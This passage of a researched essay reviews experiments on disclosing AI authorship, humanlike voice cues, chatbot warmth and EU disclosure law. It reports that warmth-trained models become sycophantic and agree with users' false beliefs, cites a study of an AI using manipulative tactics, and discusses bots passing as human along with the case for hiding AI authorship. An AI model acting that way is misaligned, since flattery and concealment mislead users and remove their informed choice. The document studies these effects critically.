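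All three groups had AI advice, but the radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses hardly distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. If so, listing alternatives can make people less critical, even though it seems to express doubt.

Doctors who saw the reasoning were 12 points more accurate than the control group, while those who saw the plain answer or the list were not significantly more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues say that the reasoning helped doctors spot the AI's mistakes. Doctors did follow wrong diagnoses less often with the reasoning than with the list, but no less often than with the plain answer. Some of the gain probably came from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80 percent) than when it gave a plain answer (75 percent). Doctors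 who saw the reasoning still did better in a further analysis that adjusted for the AI's errors.

The 80 percent figure for the list is also less certain than the number of radiologists suggests. The three formats came from separate runs of GPT-4, which made different mistakes. The list's first diagnosis was wrong in only seven cases, and in some of those the version with reasoning was right. The researchers counted a doctor as following the AI whenever their diagnoses matched, so a few cases that would mislead anybody could raise the figure a good deal. When they looked only at cases where the three formats were all right or all wrong, the reasoning had no significant advantage.

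Reasons can help only readers who are able to check them. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found that explanations reduced over-reliance on AI for easy decisions but not for hard ones. A radiologist can compare an explanation with the scan, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain often does so because they lack medical knowledge, and so can't tell whether a fluent explanation is sound.

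Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, showed people reasons against an AI's answer when their trust in the AI was high and reasons for the answer when their trust was low. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38 percent among members of the public answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Unlike a warning, the method addresses both too much trust and too little. People don't need to know the answer already, but the system must be able to estimate how much they trust it.

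### What a label needs to say

A label can help readers tell good advice from bad only if it differs between right and wrong answers, and "written by AI" is the same on both. Warnings about an AI's motives have a similar weakness when they appear on everything it writes. Telling people that a chatbot was biased made them resist its accurate corrections, and warning them that it was sycophantic hardly changed its influence.

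Marking individual answers as doubtful could work better than a blanket label, but only if the marked answers are more likely to be wrong than the others. In the example at the start, 15 of the 20 marked answers were wrong. Suppose instead that the AI is poor at judging its own mistakes and marks 20 answers at random. On average, 16 of them will be right and 4 wrong. If people again follow 70 percent of the unmarked answers and 30 percent of the marked ones, they will follow 62 percent of the right advice and 62 percent of the wrong advice. The marks then work no better than a blanket label, because for each mistake they prevent, they also stop people from following four pieces of right advice. Before adding such marks, a developer should therefore check how often the marked answers are wrong.

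When an AI can't identify its doubtful answers, the next most useful thing to disclose is how often it is right on the kind of question the reader is asking, compared with the people the reader would otherwise consult. If the game-show participants had read "This system is right on 60 percent of these cases, and people are right on 37 percent," they would have had reason to switch far more often than they did. If the system's figure had been 20 percent, they would have had reason not to switch at all.

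## What happens when an AI that says it is an AI also sounds human?

An AI that discloses it is an AI loses some responses, but it can recover some of them by sounding human. In one large field experiment with truck drivers, it recovered all of them. But sounding human doesn't make an AI's advice better. People seem more willing to accept a warm chatbot's answers, whether or not the answers are right, and training a model to be warm can make it give wrong answers more often.

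Humanlike cues are features that make an AI resemble a person, such as warmth, filler words, a name, a voice or a face. An AI can have these cues without claiming to be human. For example, a phone bot can say "um" and then state that it is an AI without saying anything false. The fictional teaching assistant in the coding tutorial, however, was a false claim to be human.

*The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents* (De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues, 2025) gives "great choice, we have the same taste" as an example of a personal touch in a sales chat. A chatbot that says this claims a taste it doesn't have, even if it has already introduced itself as a chatbot.

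### A sales call from a bot

The largest reported loss from disclosure comes from a bot that already sounded convincing. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, studied tightly structured sales calls made by human workers or voice chatbots to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. When the chatbots didn't say they were bots, they sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones.

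When the chatbot disclosed before the conversation that it was a bot, the purchase rate fell by 79.7 percent, even though it sounded human. For every 100 customers who would have bought from the undisclosed bot, only about 20 would have bought from the disclosed one, roughly what an inexperienced worker would have sold. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, ended calls sooner and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

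The experiment also varied when customers found out. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, some customers learned at the start of the conversation, some after it, some after buying, and some never. Luo and colleagues report that late disclosure reduced the damage, partly because a notice after the purchase can't prevent it. A notice between the conversation and the purchase is more informative, because customers can still decide not to buy. By then they have heard the whole offer, so they may judge the bot by how well it did, or they may have already made up their minds.

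De Cicco and colleagues ran three experiments with a working chatbot and found that disclosure before the chat did less harm than disclosure during it. In the first experiment, 160 young Europeans ordered a pizza by clicking through a menu, and those whose chatbot introduced itself as a chatbot trusted the firm less. The third experiment compared a notice before the chat with one during it. Only the notice during the chat reduced trust, and mainly among people who strongly believed that machines are inferior to humans.

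The two results are compatible, because one compares early notices with late ones and the other compares notices before a chat with notices in the middle. The participants' situations also differed. A customer who gets an unwanted sales call can hang up as soon as a bot identifies itself, while someone who has agreed to test a chatbot for a study will probably carry on whatever the opening notice says.

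The 79.7 percent figure is a poor guide to how disclosure affects advice that people ask for today. The customers hadn't asked for the call and lost nothing by refusing. They presumably thought the caller was a person unless told otherwise, so disclosure changed what they believed. By contrast, nearly everyone who used Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's unlabelled political chatbot knew that it was an AI. The structured sales call also gave customers little chance to test what the bot knew, whereas people can now question a chatbot for as long as they like. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure hurt sales less among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have used it now.

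The result is more relevant to AI systems that call people uninvited. A clinic that uses a voice bot to remind patients about a screening appointment faces the same risk that patients will hang up.

### Filler words on calls to truck drivers

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) tested whether humanlike speech can reduce that risk. They worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Its voice chatbot phoned 11,000 drivers, described a load and asked whether they could take it.

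The researchers randomly assigned drivers to six versions of the call. Two versions opened by saying that the caller was an AI customer service agent. One of these used plain speech, and the other added both interjections such as "well" and "super" and filler words such as "so, um" and "that, uh". The other four versions left out the opening statement and used plain speech, interjections only, filler words only, or both.

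The table shows approximate rates, calculated by adding the estimated effects in Xu and colleagues' online appendix to the estimated rates for the plain call.

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who showed interest in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85% | 35% |
| Plain, with disclosure | 74% | 36% |
| Interjections | 91% | 46% |
| Filler words | 92% | 55% |
| Interjections and filler words | 92% | 49% |
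| Interjections and filler words, with disclosure | 87% | 50% |

Disclosure reduced the rate from 85 to 74 percent, according to the paper's appendix. The "around 11%" reduction in the abstract is therefore 11 percentage points, or a relative fall of about 13 percent. That is far smaller than the loss in the sales experiment. Drivers had a reason to listen because the platform was offering them work.

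The response rate was about two points higher for the bot that disclosed it was an AI and used humanlike speech than for the bot that used plain speech and did not disclose, though the difference could be chance. Disclosure lowered the response rate by 11 points with plain speech and by between 5 and 6 points with humanlike speech, so drivers may have taken less notice of the label when the bot sounded human.

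Disclosure raised the share of drivers who didn't respond from 15 to 26 percent with plain speech, and from about 8 to 13 percent with humanlike speech. Both are increases of nearly three-quarters, so disclosure seems to have put off drivers in the same proportion whichever voice they heard. Humanlike speech made up for the loss by keeping more drivers on the line with or without disclosure, and there is little sign that it made them overlook the disclosure.

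Disclosure had no detectable effect on interest in the load. Both columns cover the same 10,703 drivers, so the drivers who stopped responding were probably mostly ones who wouldn't have wanted the load anyway. Interest is only a stated intention, though. A human called later to discuss the price, and the results don't include how many drivers took the job.

More humanlike speech didn't always produce more interest. Filler words alone produced about six points more interest than filler words and interjections together, a significant difference. The combination may have sounded overdone.

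After the experiment, the platform adopted the humanlike speech. The researchers then drew 1,000 drivers at random, 572 of whom had received calls from the chatbot both before and after the change. Responses were 7 points higher afterwards and interest in loads was 12 points higher. This suggests that the gains lasted beyond the experiment, but there was no control group, so changes in the freight market or in the loads on offer could explain some of the rise. The follow-up also tested only humanlike speech, so it doesn't show whether drivers kept responding to a bot that said it was an AI.

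An earlier version of the paper, *Chatbots in Logistics*, appeared in December 2022, so the fieldwork predates voice systems that can hold an open conversation. Adding "um" may have much less effect when a voice already sounds natural.

### Lifelike and cartoon speakers

A face is a stronger cue than a filler word, but looking human doesn't always help. The pooled studies had mixed results on whether people respond better to physical robots or to plain software. In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026) asked 650 American adults to imagine having dental implant surgery, then showed them a video about care after the operation. The speaker was a real woman, a nearly photorealistic AI avatar or a cartoon avatar. Some of those who saw an avatar learned beforehand that an AI had generated the video.

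| Speaker in the video | Likelihood of following the instructions (1–7) | Likelihood of returning to the dentist (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 6.52 | 6.48 |
| Lifelike avatar, undisclosed | 6.53 | 6.32 |
| Lifelike avatar, disclosed | 6.36 | 6.17 |
| Cartoon avatar, undisclosed | 6.27 | 5.97 |
| Cartoon avatar, disclosed | 6.42 | 6.16 |

Participants said they were as likely to follow the lifelike avatar as the real person, but less likely to follow the undisclosed cartoon. Neither disclosed avatar differed significantly from the real person in how likely people were to follow the instructions, but both made people less willing to return to the dentist. A patient can accept that the instructions are sound and still think less of a dentist who has an AI deliver them.

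The researchers conclude that disclosure made people less willing to return, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. They compared every avatar with the same video of a real woman, so the 0.31-point gap for the disclosed lifelike avatar reflects both replacing her and adding the notice. Compared with the same avatar without a notice, the drop is about 0.16 points, which could easily be chance. For the cartoon avatar, willingness to return was about 0.19 points higher with the notice, which could also be chance.

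If these opposite movements are real, the notice may have meant different things to different viewers. Those who saw the lifelike avatar learned from the notice that they weren't watching a real person. Those who saw the cartoon already knew that, so the notice may only have explained why a dentist was showing them a cartoon.

The scores for intending to follow the instructions were also close to the maximum of 7, which left almost no room for improvement. Nearly everyone who imagines having surgery says they will look after the wound. Real patients who have to give up smoking or hot food for several days might differ more, but the experiment didn't measure what anyone did.

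A humanlike face also evokes social stereotypes. In a second experiment with 256 people, women said they were more likely to follow instructions from a male avatar (6.69) than a female one (6.37), though the difference was only borderline significant. The instructions were identical, and the women rated the two avatars about equally clear and useful.

### What a warm tone adds

Many chatbots now use praise, sympathy and emojis to sound warm. But the experiments on medical answers and emotional support found that the same words comfort people less when they are labelled as coming from an AI. Perceived investment may be the reason, since once people know that nobody took trouble over them, better wording can't persuade them otherwise.

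Warmth can even make an AI less persuasive when people know it is an AI. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Participants read that experts recommended a budget for the project's risks, decided whether to approve it, and rated their confidence in the experts. They then talked to a chatbot that used prepared arguments to suggest the experts had exaggerated the risks.

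The chatbot was either neutral or warm, and the warm version used greetings such as "Great question" and several emojis. Some versions also explained their points through the participant's own job or hobbies. The neutral chatbot without these personal references reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or personal references alone weakened the effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but the chatbot with both was about as persuasive as the one with neither.

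Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have made the chatbot's attempt to persuade more obvious, or that emojis made it seem less competent, but they didn't test either idea. The effects of warmth alone and of personal references alone were no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for the answers' length and readability, although that adjustment may have removed part of the cues' effect.

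The chatbot's tone had no detectable effect on what people decided. Of those who had first approved the experts' budget, between 54 and 60 percent rejected it after talking to the chatbot, whichever version they used. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds without one. There was also no right decision on the budget, so following the chatbot wasn't necessarily a mistake.

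### Warmth and wrong answers

Humanlike cues do more harm if they make people accept wrong answers, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that either showed its answers as text alone or also read them aloud. People rated the information as more accurate when they also heard it. Accuracy ratings also rose when the system called itself "I" instead of "the system", but only in one context.

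*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that measured whether people adopted a chatbot's answers. In it, 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's help. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three, and participants could check its answers online. One group had a neutral chatbot, and the other had a warm one that gave the same answers but added emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer at the end.

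People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, an effect that just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.030). The estimate implies that someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a two-in-three chance of accepting it from the warm one. Warmth increased agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that effect just missed significance (*p* = 0.057). The paper presents the result for wrong answers as evidence that warmth increases over-reliance on AI, but there is no good reason to think that the two effects differ.

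The most natural reading is that a warm chatbot makes people agree with it more in general. But the effect of warmth across all answers wasn't significant either (*p* = 0.077), so even this conclusion needs a larger experiment to confirm it. Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. That depended mostly on the person. 82 participants consulted websites on all six questions, and 63 never did.

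These experiments may understate the effect of warmth, because both compared a fairly friendly chatbot with a very friendly one. Participants rated even the neutral chatbots above the middle of the warmth scale.

They also changed only the tone of the answers, whereas developers who train a model to be warm may change the substance too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took replies from real chatbot conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style with the same meaning. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and tested each model before and after this training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

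The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four. The increase was smallest for trivia, at 4.9 percentage points, and largest for the medical questions, at 8.6. It also depended on what else the user had written:

| What the message contained | Extra wrong answers from warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
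| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The people most likely to want a warm reply may therefore get the least reliable one. In one of the paper's examples, a user feels down and thinks that the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

Training of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept nearly all their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had smaller and less consistent effects.

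The researchers suggest that models pick up the link from human conversation, in which people often soften or avoid an unwelcome truth to be kind. If so, developers might avoid the link by training models on examples of warm disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. All five models date from 2024, and companies may now use more elaborate training, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

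The two problems would make each other worse. Suppose a neutral chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and people follow 80 percent of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. They act on 64 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Now suppose a warm version makes 7.4 more errors and roughly doubles the odds that people follow any given answer, as these two studies estimate. People would still act on about 64 right answers, because they would follow a larger share of a smaller number, but they would act on about 18 wrong ones. The studies used different models and questions, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how warmth could lead people to act on more answers without helping anyone.

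### Does a human voice make disclosure affordable or pointless?

One reading of this evidence is that humanlike cues give companies less reason to hide their AI, because these cues can prevent the loss of customers that companies expect from disclosure. In the freight experiment, the disclosed bot with humanlike speech did at least as well as the plain bot that disclosed nothing. In the second experiment by De Cicco and colleagues, disclosure no longer reduced trust in the firm when the chatbot gave a strong sense of human contact.

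This argument depends on which bots a company compares. If its bot already sounds human, the company only has to decide whether the bot should disclose that it is an AI, and 87 percent of drivers responded with disclosure, compared with 92 percent without it. Humanlike speech roughly halves the number of responses a company gains by not disclosing, but some incentive not to disclose remains.

On the other reading, a label should make people think twice, and a humanlike voice defeats that purpose by restoring their earlier willingness. The freight results support this only in part. Drivers reacted to the label in about the same proportion with either voice, so it still gave them information that some of them used. But among drivers who heard the disclosure, humanlike speech raised interest from 36 to 50 percent, although the work on offer was no better.

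Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to greater trust. Their evidence is that drivers revealed more information to the humanlike bot. Sharing more may not be in a driver's interest, since one who mentions that their truck is empty could have less room to bargain when a human calls about the price.

Which reading is right depends on what the label is for. An AI can sound human and still let people decide whether to deal with an AI at all, as long as the disclosure comes early and people understand it. But if the label is meant to make people weigh the advice more carefully, a plain one does little by itself, and a warm manner probably works against it. Warnings about a sycophantic chatbot lowered people's trust in it without detectably changing its influence, so adding a warning may not be enough.

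A better experiment would vary the label, how human the advice sounds and whether it is correct, then measure how much right and wrong advice people follow in each group. Until then, it makes sense to distinguish humanlike cues that can alter the content of the advice from those that can't. Adding filler words to a fixed script doesn't make it less accurate, but training a model to be warmer can introduce errors. A developer should therefore compare the warm model's errors with the original's, using messages from users who are upset or already believe the wrong answer.

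## What should be disclosed, and what does hiding it cost?

Advisers who use AI should say so before people act on the advice, and should say who is responsible for it. Hiding the AI can make people more likely to act on advice, but the gain is usually small except in unsolicited calls, and people who find out later lose more trust than people who knew from the start. Since August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI. The law lets organisations publish AI-written text without a label if a competent person has checked it and someone takes responsibility for it.

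### Bots that people took for human

The trade-off between openness and results is easiest to see in a game. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner. In each round, both players separately choose whether to cooperate. They earn more if both cooperate than if neither does, but a player earns the most by not cooperating when the other does.

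About half of the participants played with a person and half with a bot, whose algorithm rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and punished long runs of selfishness. Regardless of who the partner really was, the researchers told each participant that it was a human or a bot, and this was false for about half of them.

Averaged over partners labeled as bots and as humans, people cooperated 46 percent of the time with actual bots and 41 percent with actual humans. But they cooperated about ten points less when they believed their partner was a bot, which eliminated the bots' advantage. For most of the game, people cooperated less with a partner they knew was a bot than with one they knew was human. The two rates became equal only near the end, because cooperation between humans had declined.

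The label made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round on, people were less willing to cooperate with a supposed bot, whatever their partner had done so far. Some of the ten points may come from how the bots responded. When a bot's earnings fell below the expected level, its algorithm lowered that level and became less likely to attempt mutual cooperation, so a small reluctance at the start could have grown.

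Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried an honest remedy, telling 190 other people that they were playing with a bot and that the data suggested people do better when they treat the bot as human. These people cooperated no more than those told only that their partner was a bot.

However, cooperating in a game is different from acting on advice. People may betray a bot because they don't feel guilty about it, whereas someone who ignores good advice mostly harms themselves. The experiment also took place in late 2017 and early 2018, when few people had talked to a capable AI.

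### The case for hiding or delaying disclosure

The argument for hiding an AI's authorship is that some people would reject good advice if they knew it came from an AI. Employees in the call centre corrected fewer of their mistakes when they thought an AI had pointed them out, and a patient who ignores a correct warning could lose much more. The failed remedy in the game suggests that telling people to overcome their bias may not work.

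Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare hidden bots to blind auditions, in which musicians play behind a screen so that their gender can't influence the jury. People sometimes accept not knowing whom they are dealing with because it leads to better decisions. The researchers argue that the people who deal with bots must decide whether bots may pass as human, and that a bot can't ask for permission each time, because asking would reveal that it is a bot. People would have to agree to a general policy in advance.

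A service could tell people when they join that some of its messages come from an AI, but not which ones. This is the closest equivalent to a blind audition, where the jury knows there is a screen. Students in the London economics course received feedback on roughly these terms. This arrangement removes much of the deception, but anyone who wants only human advice has to leave the service.

Delaying disclosure is a milder option. A reader could judge the advice on its merits, then learn that an AI wrote it while there is still time to ignore it. In the sales calls, late disclosure reduced purchases less than early disclosure did. But a late notice doesn't let people decide whether to have the conversation, and someone who has already told a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage can't take the information back.

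Either argument works only if the label lowers uptake by a meaningful amount and the advice is better than what people would do without it. There is little sign in the experiments on forecasts and political messages that the label lowers uptake much. The adviser is also a poor judge of whether the advice is good, since a firm selling a bad investment has as much reason as one selling a good investment to complain that its customers are biased against AI. Even in the call centre, where the label did lower uptake, the company could have been open about the AI and still gained from using it.

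### The case against hiding

Hiding an AI takes a choice away from people even when its advice is good. A patient may want a person to consider her case, and she is entitled to that preference even if an AI is more accurate. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt responded to the experiment by saying he hoped people would have a default right to know they are dealing with an AI in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that developers who pursue efficiency can easily overlook the benefits of dealing with another person.

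People also need to know who can explain or correct advice that turns out to be wrong. A patient who believes a nurse made a mistake will probably complain about the nurse. If an AI actually made the mistake, thousands of other patients may have received the same wrong advice, and complaints that name the AI would help the clinic notice the pattern.

Knowing who or what wrote advice can also help people judge it. A lawyer who has seen a chatbot invent court cases has good reason to check its next citation, but won't think to if the memo carries a colleague's name. On average, though, plain AI labels haven't helped people tell good advice from bad, which weakens this argument in practice. The argument from consent doesn't depend on labels helping, because people can have a right to know something that wouldn't improve their decisions.

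Hiding AI authorship can also harm honest advisers. If patients discover that one clinic passed off AI messages as its doctors' own, they may start to doubt messages from every clinic, even the ones doctors wrote. The clinic that hid the AI gets all of the benefit but bears only part of the loss of trust.

Some evidence suggests that distrust spreads in this way. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked to an AI that used manipulative tactics, and only some saw an interface that exposed the tactics as they talked. After a debriefing, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups. Neither group talked to an honest AI, so part of the fall may come from taking part in a study about manipulation. The experiment also concerned hidden tactics rather than hidden authorship.

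### What happens when people find out

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) compared disclosing AI authorship at the start with exposing it afterwards. They showed 1,500 American adults four social media posts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all four.

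Four groups of participants saw the posts with either no mention of AI, a statement that no AI was involved, a label saying AI had edited them, or a label saying AI had generated them. A fifth group saw the posts without a label and read at the end that, according to news reports, the CDC had used AI for such posts and had decided not to say so.

Disclosure at the start lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale and the odds of answering a question about their content correctly by 17 percent. Participants answered about 79 percent of the questions correctly, and from that level the fall in odds means a drop to about 76 percent, or roughly a quarter of a question out of eight. The paper overstates this loss by describing it as 17 percent less information retained. The badge probably didn't distract people, because they learned as much from posts with a similar badge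 denying any use of AI as from posts without a badge.

Each post also linked to more information. Disclosure had no detectable effect on how many people clicked the link, but clicks were so rare that the researchers could have missed even a halving or doubling of the odds of a click.

Revealing the use of AI late mainly damaged people's opinion of the CDC. Those who learned about it at the end rated the agency half a point less trustworthy than those who had known from the start, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. They also thought it was less transparent.

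The paper is inconsistent about whether early disclosure hurt trust in the agency. It reports that disclosure lowered trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but also that early disclosure had no effect on the agency's credibility. Both could be true if the first figure includes people who found out late. If early disclosure had no effect in two groups, and finding out late lowered trust by half a point in a third group of the same size, the average drop would be 0.17 points.

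The exposed group learned at the same time that an AI had made the posts, that the CDC had hidden this, and that journalists had caught the agency. The experiment therefore can't show how people would react if the CDC had volunteered the information a little late. Long and colleagues also measured trust only moments after the revelation, and trust might recover or fall further with time.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust at the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people on how disclosing AI use affects trust in the person who used it. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students trusted a professor 16 percent less after learning the professor had used AI for grading, and that clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less. Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use. Schilke and Reimann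 write in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that being upfront may therefore be the better policy.

These are losses of trust in a person, not drops in how many people act on the advice. A student who thinks less of a professor may still correct the mistakes that the professor's AI pointed out. But people who distrust an adviser may not come back for more advice.

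### When hiding pays the adviser

A simple condition combines these results. Hiding the AI pays the adviser only if

gain in uptake > chance of discovery × loss of trust

The gain and the loss from hiding AI authorship need the same unit, such as the number of times people act on the adviser's advice. The loss is the drop caused by exposure minus the drop that disclosure would have caused.

Suppose a clinic sends 1,000 AI-written messages a year, and patients act on 30 more of them if the clinic hides the AI's role. If patients found out and then ignored 300 later messages they would otherwise have acted on, hiding the AI's role would increase the expected number of messages acted on only if the chance of discovery were below 10 percent.

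The chance that hidden AI authorship is discovered can be high even if each message is very unlikely to reveal it, because one discovery can expose the whole practice. If each message independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the AI, the chance that at least one of 1,000 messages does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Hiding the AI would then increase the total number of times people follow the clinic's advice only if exposure led them to follow later advice fewer than about 48 fewer times.

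No experiment has measured all three quantities for the same adviser. Long and colleagues measured a loss of trust, but not how much advice people would later ignore because of it, and laboratory studies can't show how often real advisers get caught. The condition is more useful for showing when hiding is pointless. Nearly everyone who used the unlabelled political chatbot already knew it was an AI, so leaving out the label gained its operator almost nothing.

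The condition describes only the adviser's interest. Under it, a patient who follows wrong advice is as much a gain as one who follows right advice, and the trust that honest advisers lose is left out. Any concealment that nobody can discover also meets the condition, since any gain is then large enough. But the patient loses the same choice whether or not she finds out, and if she never does, she can't object.

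Counting only the benefit to the patient would fix part of this problem, but it still wouldn't establish consent. Patients are free to refuse a treatment that would help them, and a doctor who gave it secretly would wrong them even if it worked.

### Wording, human review and reasons

Small changes in wording don't seem to reduce the credibility an adviser may lose by disclosing AI use at the start. Long and colleagues found no significant difference between "edited by AI" and "generated by AI", and the estimate for "edited" was slightly worse. According to Ober, Schilke and Reimann found in their experiments that trust also fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output.

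Explaining what the AI did may reduce trust less than a bare label does. Long and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi in which a label made readers trust headlines less, largely because they assumed an AI had done everything. The loss disappeared when readers saw a definition that limited the AI to tasks such as improving clarity. The Hungarian employees likewise responded better to a supervisor's review that an AI had refined than to AI text passed on unchanged. Readers may care more about what the human did than about whether a human was involved.

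Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, offer an explanation for why brief reassurance fails. In their experiment, people who learned that someone had used AI saw that person's way of working as less typical, then saw the person as less committed, and then as less authentic. Commitment is close to perceived investment, and a note that somebody glanced over the text does little to show commitment. But if the penalty begins with AI use seeming unusual, it should shrink as AI use becomes normal.

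More detail can also create doubts. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of how the newsroom had used AI. Not every form of disclosure lowered trust, but the researchers describe a trade-off between readers' wish for transparency and their trust in AI-assisted news. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) reviews research with similar findings. Focus groups wanted more than a bare label when AI had done substantial work, and disclosure in advertising had both positive and negative effects.

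An adviser could also give a reason for using AI. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial in which an AI phones customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. For half of the 8,000 planned customers, the AI adds a sentence saying why it is making the call, for instance that customers get an earlier appointment. The main outcome is whether the customer books an appointment, so this is a rare test of how wording affects real behaviour. The registry entry lists no results.

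According to the entry, all customers due for a call on a given day go into the same group, and the calls were to run for less than four weeks, so a few unusual days could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the wording. The entry also doesn't specify whether the standard introduction identifies the caller as an AI. If it doesn't, the trial will test disclosure and justification together.

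At a consulting firm, disclosure appeared to help. In *GPT in the Loop* (Yang, Allen and colleagues, 2024), 27 managers judged slide decks that two junior analysts had prepared for imaginary clients. For each client, the analysts had made one deck on their own and revised another with ChatGPT. Sixteen managers knew which was which, and 11 didn't.

Managers who knew whether analysts had used AI said they would use a larger share of the AI-assisted decks than managers who didn't know, by about 13 percentage points. Knowing raised the share just as much for decks made without AI, so the benefit didn't come from the AI label in particular. It may have come from removing uncertainty, since managers who didn't know suspected AI in 77 percent of the decks, whether or not the analysts had used it.

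The two groups also sat in different classrooms, so a livelier discussion in one room could have produced the same result. The experiment took place in June 2023 with a small number of managers, so it is at most weak evidence that disclosure can help when readers already suspect AI use.

Even when managers were told that analysts had made a deck without ChatGPT, they said 41 percent of the time that the analysts had used it. Managers strongly wanted junior analysts to disclose their use of AI, but were less willing to disclose their own to their supervisors. A voluntary rule would penalize the people who comply, which is a reason to require disclosure from everyone or from no one.

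### The law in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of chatbots, voice bots and similar systems to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. Organisations that use AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must label it. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to AI-generated text, images, audio and video, but readers don't normally see these.

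The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadline for adding the machine-readable marks to 2 December 2026 for providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*). The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI was not delayed.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explains how these duties apply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The table applies the guidelines to different kinds of advice.

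| Kind of advice | Does Article 50 require a notice that people can see or hear? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot answers a patient's or customer's questions | Yes, unless it is obvious that it is an AI |
| An AI drafts a reply, and a doctor properly reviews it and sends it | No |
| A consultant uses AI to write advice for one client on complying with regulations | No, because the text isn't public |
| A website publishes an AI-written comparison of diets for a disease, unchecked | Yes |
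| The same comparison, after a competent person has checked it and with a publisher responsible for it | No |

Other laws may still require a notice where Article 50 doesn't, for example when a high-risk AI system helps make a decision about someone.

One service can trigger several disclosure duties. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a lifelike AI avatar that advises a financial firm's customers. Customers must be told that they are talking to an AI, and the avatar's speech and appearance need machine-readable marks. If the system judges customers' stress from their faces and voices, the firm must tell them. If the firm publishes market commentary that nobody has properly reviewed, that needs a label.

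The rules require chatbots to disclose that they are AI by the start of the first interaction, so providers can't wait until the user has heard the advice. For public text, the Commission's example of first exposure is the start of the publication, so a notice at the foot of an article, like the one in the British experiment on basic income, would be harder to defend.

A bare notice such as "You are interacting with an AI system" satisfies the rules for chatbots in most cases. Calling the system an "assistant" or stating generally that a website's services use AI is not enough. Having people agree at the outset to receive advice from either humans or AIs, without knowing which, would therefore not be enough either.

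The European Commission expects more disclosure when people could easily be misled, such as when they get financial, legal or health advice. Providers will probably need to repeat the notice during the conversation in these cases. An AI must also say that it is an AI when someone asks, and an AI agent that books, buys or negotiates for someone must say whom it represents. These disclosures do not indicate how accurate the advice is.

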